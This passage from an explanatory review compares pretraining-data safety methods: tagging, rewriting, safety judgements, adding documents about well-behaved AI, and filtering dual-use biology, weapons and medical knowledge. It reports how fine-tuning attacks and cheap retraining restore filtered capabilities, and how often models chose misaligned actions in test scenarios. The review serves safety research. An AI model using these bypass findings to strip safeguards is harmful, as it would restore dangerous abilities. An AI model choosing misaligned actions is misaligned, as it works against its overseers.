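Models trained without the harmful sentences could still reverse what they knew about side effects. Removing every bad outcome prevented this, but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. With safety judgements, accuracy was 75 per cent. Rewriting did worst here partly because the researchers' template described the outcome as dangerous and kept the link between drug and outcome, so the harmful fact stayed in the text.

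To add the judgements, the researchers split each document into segments of about 100 words without breaking sentences. A small classifier with 600 million parameters labelled each segment, and its judgement was inserted after the segment. If the segment was unsafe, the judgement also named the kind of harm and was followed by an end-of-text marker. The model thus learned to write a short segment, judge it, and stop if it judged the segment unsafe. The post-training examples used the same format.

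The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared it with an ordinary model and with the model released by Maini and colleagues. All three refused nearly every direct harmful request. After the models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time against the ordinary model and Maini's model, and more than 60 per cent of the time against Maini's model with SafeBeam. Attacks on the model with safety judgements succeeded 7 per cent of the time, and none succeeded after harmless fine-tuning.

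These low rates depend on the company keeping control of the model. The researchers mixed about 30 of each model's own post-training examples into the attacker's data, and they started the new model's answers with the marker that opens a safety judgement. Nobody can impose these two measures on the users of an open-weight model, and without them the rates rose to 20.75 per cent after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

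The team also trained a model on the judgements only in post-training. It recognised 80 per cent of unsafe answers, while the model trained on judgements across the whole corpus recognised 91 per cent. Both withstood harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning made the post-training-only model stop judging its text much faster. The full method outperformed both this model and an ordinary one at sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. These larger experiments did not test deletion on the same corpus, so the evidence that judgements work better than deletion comes from the artificial world.

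### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* offers the most direct comparison of removing bad examples and adding good ones, though it covers the behaviour of AI systems, not abuse or crime. To supply the good examples, language models wrote millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. Many were written as news articles, research papers or textbook chapters, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens.

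The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action in the scenarios based on articles. The prompt for the post-trained models included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pre-training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed and good examples added | 4% | 7% |

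Adding good examples helped far more than filtering. The researchers wrote these examples around the same scenarios they used for testing, so the 9 per cent figure overstates the benefit. However, they wrote none for a second set of scenarios based on textbooks, and the base model's misaligned choices there fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

How well the added documents worked depended heavily on their content. In a separate test, the team added public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific choices, perhaps because most of their text was about plot and scenery.

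The good examples also worked when they were added after pre-training. The team trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, the same rate as the model that had seen about ten times as many of these documents throughout its training. A developer could therefore try this method on an existing base model, whereas deleting text requires repeating pre-training.

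Harmless fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens barely changed the behaviour of any model, including the unfiltered one, so this test doesn't show that filtering or the additions made behaviour more durable.

The tests were simple choices between two written options, and the team trained each model only once. Ordinary training can also produce similar scores. Olmo 2, a published model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt. It was trained on a different corpus and more extensively, so the comparison doesn't show that the added documents were unnecessary. But a large developer might gain less from them than this experiment suggests.

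### Less harmful text or more safety text?

Most of these gains came in experiments that also added text about safety. The models may therefore have improved because they had more training on safety, in which case the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of deletion.

This is largely right about rewriting and refusals. Maini and colleagues compared filtering alone with no filtering, but they did not add the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons to the unfiltered corpus. If a model trained on that mix had also reached 20 per cent, filtering would have contributed nothing. They also didn't test whether the same refusal dialogues would have worked as well in post-training, where developers normally put them.

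New text teaching good behaviour is a less convincing explanation for tagging's advantage over filtering. Korbak and colleagues used the same scores for filtering and tagging, and trained all their models on the same number of tokens. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the passages they filtered out. In both experiments, the tagged models received labels but no new text teaching good behaviour, yet tagging reduced toxicity more than filtering did when the prompt used the tag.

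*Alignment Pretraining* tested filtering and adding good examples both separately and together, so it can distinguish their effects. After post-training, filtering lowered misaligned choices by 6 points without the good examples and by 2 points with them. With a prompt that gave no instruction about being an assistant or behaving well, filtering on top of the good examples raised misaligned choices slightly, from 13 to 16 per cent. Filtering seems to have affected the base model, but most of that effect disappeared once the developer added good examples.

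The same experiment shows that not all extra text about AI helps. After post-training, the model trained on invented documents about misbehaving AI throughout pre-training chose the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the filtered model. When the team added the bad examples only near the end of pre-training, the figure was 42 or 43 per cent. This fits the researchers' suggestion that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct later.

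### Costs and the information that remains

Deletion usually takes the least work of these methods. Every method except adding safe text requires the developer to find the harmful text first, so the classifier's mistakes affect tagging and rewriting too. These mistakes do less damage than wrong deletions. For example, a medical page wrongly tagged as harmful stays in the corpus.

| Method | Cost beyond finding harmful text | Information kept | Evidence compared with deletion |
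|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | A few extra tokens, and control over how the model generates text | Nearly everything | Less toxic output in fair tests, but only with the right prompt and in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Rewriting | A language model has to write new pages | Many facts, with some losses and inventions | Fewer successful attacks, but with extra safety text |
| Refusals and moral lessons | A language model has to write new dialogues and articles | The subject, but few details | Fewer successful attacks, but with extra safety text |
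| Safety judgements | A classifier has to label every segment | Nearly everything, if nothing is deleted | Much better in an artificial world, untested against deletion on web text |
| Adding good conduct | A language model has to write new documents | Everything | Much better on choices by AI systems, in a test that separated the two |

Rewriting adds proportionally more computation when the model being trained is small. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two calculations per parameter to write a token and about six to train on one. By that measure, writing SafeWeb with an 8-billion-parameter model took about a quarter as much computation as training the 1.7-billion-parameter model, not counting the computation needed to read the original pages. For a 100-billion-parameter model, with the same rewriter and proportion of rewritten text, the share would be less than 0.5 per cent.

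It isn't clear how much useful knowledge rewriting preserves. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Sam and colleagues' filtered model scored 6 per cent, while the model with additions from the beginning scored 12.7. Maini and colleagues' filtered model did slightly better on the same test than their model with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, scoring 34.6 per cent against 33.3. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 1 point for filtering.

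Keeping a page's information is useful if the page is about lynching but dangerous if it explains how to make a nerve agent. Tagging the page leaves the instructions intact, and a model told to preserve the facts when rewriting it may keep the instructions too. For this kind of technical knowledge, a developer may prefer filtering because it removes the information.

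## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but it usually leaves the knowledge in place. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data is meant to leave the model without a useful answer even when it tries to comply.

This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them and the developer can't recall the copies.

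### A filter for dual-use biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and others on text with much of the dual-use biology removed. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a separate stage with extra scientific papers and instructions, and the team filtered the text in that stage too.

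The filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a word list and sends them to a classifier. To make the list, Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on dual-use biology. The team kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology.

The classifier then scored each flagged document in pieces, and a document failed if any piece had an estimated chance of being dangerous above 1.05 per cent. The labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same information on an ordinary web page. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

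The team tested for dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons but not hazardous in themselves. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of the questions right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

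| Filter | Documents removed, main stage and last stage | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 8.42%, 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the last stage | 8.42%, 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing with the options hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing with the options shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, since dropping 405 questions can't have removed every clue.

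General ability barely changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model guesses the final word of a passage, so the increase is weak evidence that filtering made the model more capable.

The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer biology exams and were less used to the format. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on WMDP, so the gap between them stayed the same.

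### Retraining the filtered models

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on the dual-use papers for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by the best post-training methods. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps or fewer had usually been enough to undo such methods.

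Training on harmless text is an even easier way to break a safeguard, and it can happen by accident when a company adapts a model to its own documents. The team trained the models on Wikipedia articles for the same number of steps. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't rise, whereas the post-training safeguards quickly stopped working. This is the clearest advantage of filtering over post-training safeguards, because articles on other subjects can weaken a model's tendency to refuse but can't teach it the virology that was filtered out.

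O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the 10,000-step figure because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

### Filtering added to post-training safeguards

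Filtering did not replace post-training safeguards in these experiments. The main alternative the team tested was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal state while ordinary text leaves it unchanged. Before any retraining, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering when the model was shown the multiple-choice options, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden.

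Filtering and circuit breaking fail in different circumstances. Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. To test this, the team wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appear in the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, but the models with circuit breaking did not.

Models with both safeguards were the most robust overall, and they also resisted prompts with several worked examples. But retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt defeated every defence the team tried.

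The failure with abstracts is less serious than it looks if the user has to find the right paper, because someone who can find it can also read it. It matters more if the model can search the web itself and explain what it finds to a beginner.

The team also tried adding false information by having Claude rewrite the dual-use papers with invented facts and mixing the results into the last training stage. This worked no better than filtering, and it raised the models' scores on several tests, perhaps because even false text about biology made them better at spotting plausible answers.

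None of the models in the main experiments had gone through ordinary safety training, so the results don't show whether filtering reduces the number of safety examples a developer needs. They support the claim that filtering makes alignment "easier" only in the sense of making it more durable.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic targeted a wider range of subjects, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers on synthetic documents that Claude wrote in answer to harmless science questions and harmful ones.

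| Classifier | How it works |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | A small language model learns from labelled examples |
| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules |
| Comparison of losses | A document is suspicious if a model specialised in harmful material predicts it much better than an ordinary model does |
| fastText | A very cheap classifier counts words and word pairs |
| Named entities | A program looks for names on a list of sensitive terms |

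The prompted model had the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. The small fine-tuned model scored 0.94, so the team used it for the first pass and tried adding either the list of names or a second check by Claude.

The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on questions about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which the classifier had done well. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, so they chose the small model alone.

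At their preferred threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The team describes this as a 33 per cent reduction, because it measures accuracy above the 25 per cent that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model answers about three fewer questions in a hundred correctly, a real but small drop in absolute terms. The unfiltered model already scored poorly on these subjects, so it is unclear how much filtering would lower the score of a much more capable model.

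Performance in chemistry and biology dropped first when the team filtered too aggressively. At the chosen threshold, the team found no significant loss in those subjects, general knowledge, prose or code. Results for mathematics were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. The team did not try to retrain the filtered models and lists this as future work.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

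Useful and unwanted information often appear in the same document. One sample document in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is about a water-saving farm and mentions food poisoning in passing. A token filter can remove the few words about disease and keep the rest.

To filter out medicine in this way, Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token. Medical documents are easy to collect, but few datasets mark which words in them are medical. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, to cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

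Running this tool on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a smaller classifier. This classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, which helps it distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. When the researchers deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

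They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. This is the reciprocal of Reflection's measure of compute efficiency.

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest model, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when the researchers replaced medical tokens with a blank marker. The larger figure is probably an extrapolation, because the smallest model in the experiment had 61 million parameters, and by the usual rule for models trained this way, one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would suit a model with only about 20 million. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of filter is very wide.

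On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models did about as well as guessing. Scores in science and the humanities held up, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

The relearning results were more mixed. The researchers trained each filtered model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a post-training method meant to erase knowledge. The figures below are for the 1.8-billion-parameter models.

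| Safeguard | Tokens needed to catch up, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary pre-training | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 times as many |
| Keeping medical tokens visible but not training on them | 3 times as many |
| Replacing medical tokens with a marker | 13 times as many |

Document filtering was therefore only modestly more durable than unlearning by this measure, but the advantage of every kind of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

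### Restoring a protein model for 80 dollars

Filtering looks much less durable in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study led partly from the UK's AI Security Institute. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters, and can then help predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. These models are usually open-weight, and filtering is already their standard safeguard.

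The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, removing different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the database's entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11 per cent.

Filtering worked selectively, and better in larger models. The table shows how much ability the models lost on viral proteins. The mutation score is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations, where 1 is a perfect match. The contact score is the precision with which a model identifies parts of a protein that touch when the protein folds.

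| Parameters | Fall in mutation score | Fall in contact score | Calculations needed to restore prediction of hidden letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.6 points | 0.3 to 0.4 billion billion |
| 650 million | 0.07 | 1.7 points | 4.1 to 4.6 billion billion |
| 3 billion | 0.12 | 2.8 points | 14 to 24 billion billion |

On other proteins, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones, and the two largest were slightly better at predicting contacts. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but just as much on other mutations.

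The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. One family accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's decline in performance at predicting hidden letters, partly because unfiltered models are especially good at that family. For several other families, filtering had little effect on predictions of mutations.

The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all the lost ability at every model size. Retraining the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 to rent for that time. The retrained models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

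Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

### Why the findings on durability differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what filtering is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with other safeguards and found it more than ten times as durable. Maiwald and colleagues compared it with the resources available to an attacker and found that undoing it takes few of them, which can be true even of a model where filtering outlasts other safeguards.

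The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about as much computation as restoring the largest protein model. The attack trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens, which takes about 13 billion billion calculations at six per parameter for each token. Restoring the protein model took 14 to 24 billion billion. Maiwald and colleagues call that repair cheap, and they estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

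That condition is the most important difference between the two cases. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, already sorted by virus, and the team left the cost of collecting them out of its estimate. Nobody publishes a similarly organized collection of weapons instructions. To teach these to a language model, an attacker would have to find and check them, which takes some of the expertise they hoped to get from the model.

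Retraining on the filtered-out data also gives an attacker less with a language model than with a protein model. A person who has collected the missing papers can already read them, so retraining a language model adds convenience and perhaps some explanation. Nobody can tell from a list of protein sequences what a new mutation would do, so retraining a protein model on public data gives the attacker a new ability. A weak safeguard is therefore more dangerous for a protein model.

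The studies also disagree about how much better filtering is than post-training. O'Brien and colleagues report a factor of more than ten, while Rathi and Radford found a factor of only 1.5 for filtering whole documents. The studies compared filtering with different post-training methods and measured recovery to different levels. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens needed for full recovery. Their unlearned model recovered much of its knowledge almost at once and then improved more slowly, so a test that stopped at partial recovery would have made filtering look far better.

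The effect of model size also depends on how relearning is measured. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pre-training to relearn medicine, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share to relearn viral proteins. But Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pre-training text, as developers normally do, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion tokens. When larger models get more pre-training, the share needed to relearn can fall even if the amount rises. The cost of an attack probably rises with model size in both cases, but a determined group could still afford it if it rose a hundredfold, from $80 to $8,000.

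The durability of filtering therefore depends heavily on who controls the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that removing data on one family of viruses mostly affected predictions for that family, and that their models did not easily make up the loss from data on other families. If a laboratory kept new data on a dangerous virus private, models trained on everything else would probably remain worse at predictions about that virus.

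### What developers remove

Developers of biological models have gone furthest with this kind of filtering. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, such filters slow or deter attackers but don't block them. Language models that write code could weaken the filters further by helping people without much technical skill retrain a biological model. Scale, a company that worked on tests for biological models, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's internal layers, where common techniques can recover it.

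OpenAI's gpt-oss is a prominent example of a language model trained on filtered data, though O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't describe its filter for hazardous biology in detail. OpenAI also tried extensively to retrain gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it, but didn't report how many examples or steps it used, so outsiders can't compare its attacks with the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

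Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next.

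*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with the main differences in post-training. If so, Moonshot probably removed hacking examples and exercises from post-training rather than pre-training data, after the base model had already learned from whatever its original corpus contained.

Hacking skills are also harder to filter out than knowledge of virology. A model that can read code, find mistakes in it and test its own programs has most of the skills needed to attack software, and it learned them from ordinary programming. Anthropic raises this problem in a post on GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities. Some of these abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor any other method can separate them cleanly.

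A model's remaining ability matters because its other safeguards may be weak, which would leave the limits of its skill as the main protection. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

### The cost to biology, chemistry and security work

The filters in these studies remove a lot of harmless science. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. Used alone, the list removed 8.42 per cent of the main corpus. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94 per cent, because the classifier rated almost nine in ten of the listed documents as more likely harmless than dangerous.

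Standard tests are bad at detecting this loss. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology questions to check that the model still knew harmless biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous ones. That is reasonable for judging whether the filter left unrelated knowledge intact, but the test doesn't cover the work of virologists and geneticists, who are most likely to notice the difference. Chen and colleagues also used exam questions to test chemistry and biology, and these are far from the problems of a research laboratory.

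A protein model that can't predict how a virus might mutate is less useful both to someone designing a dangerous virus and to someone designing a vaccine against it. A narrower filter can do less damage to the model's predictions. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses harmed viral prediction nearly two-thirds as much as the broadest filter did, with about one-fortieth as many entries removed. But those are also the viruses that vaccine researchers most need to study.

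Security work has the same difficulty. Defenders write attacks on their own systems to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a fix works, so a model that can't write attacks helps them less.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use papers only when it is working for trusted users. This relies on the weakness they found with abstracts, that a filtered model can still use what it reads. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model further on the missing text. Neither arrangement works for an open-weight release, because the developer has to choose one version for everybody.
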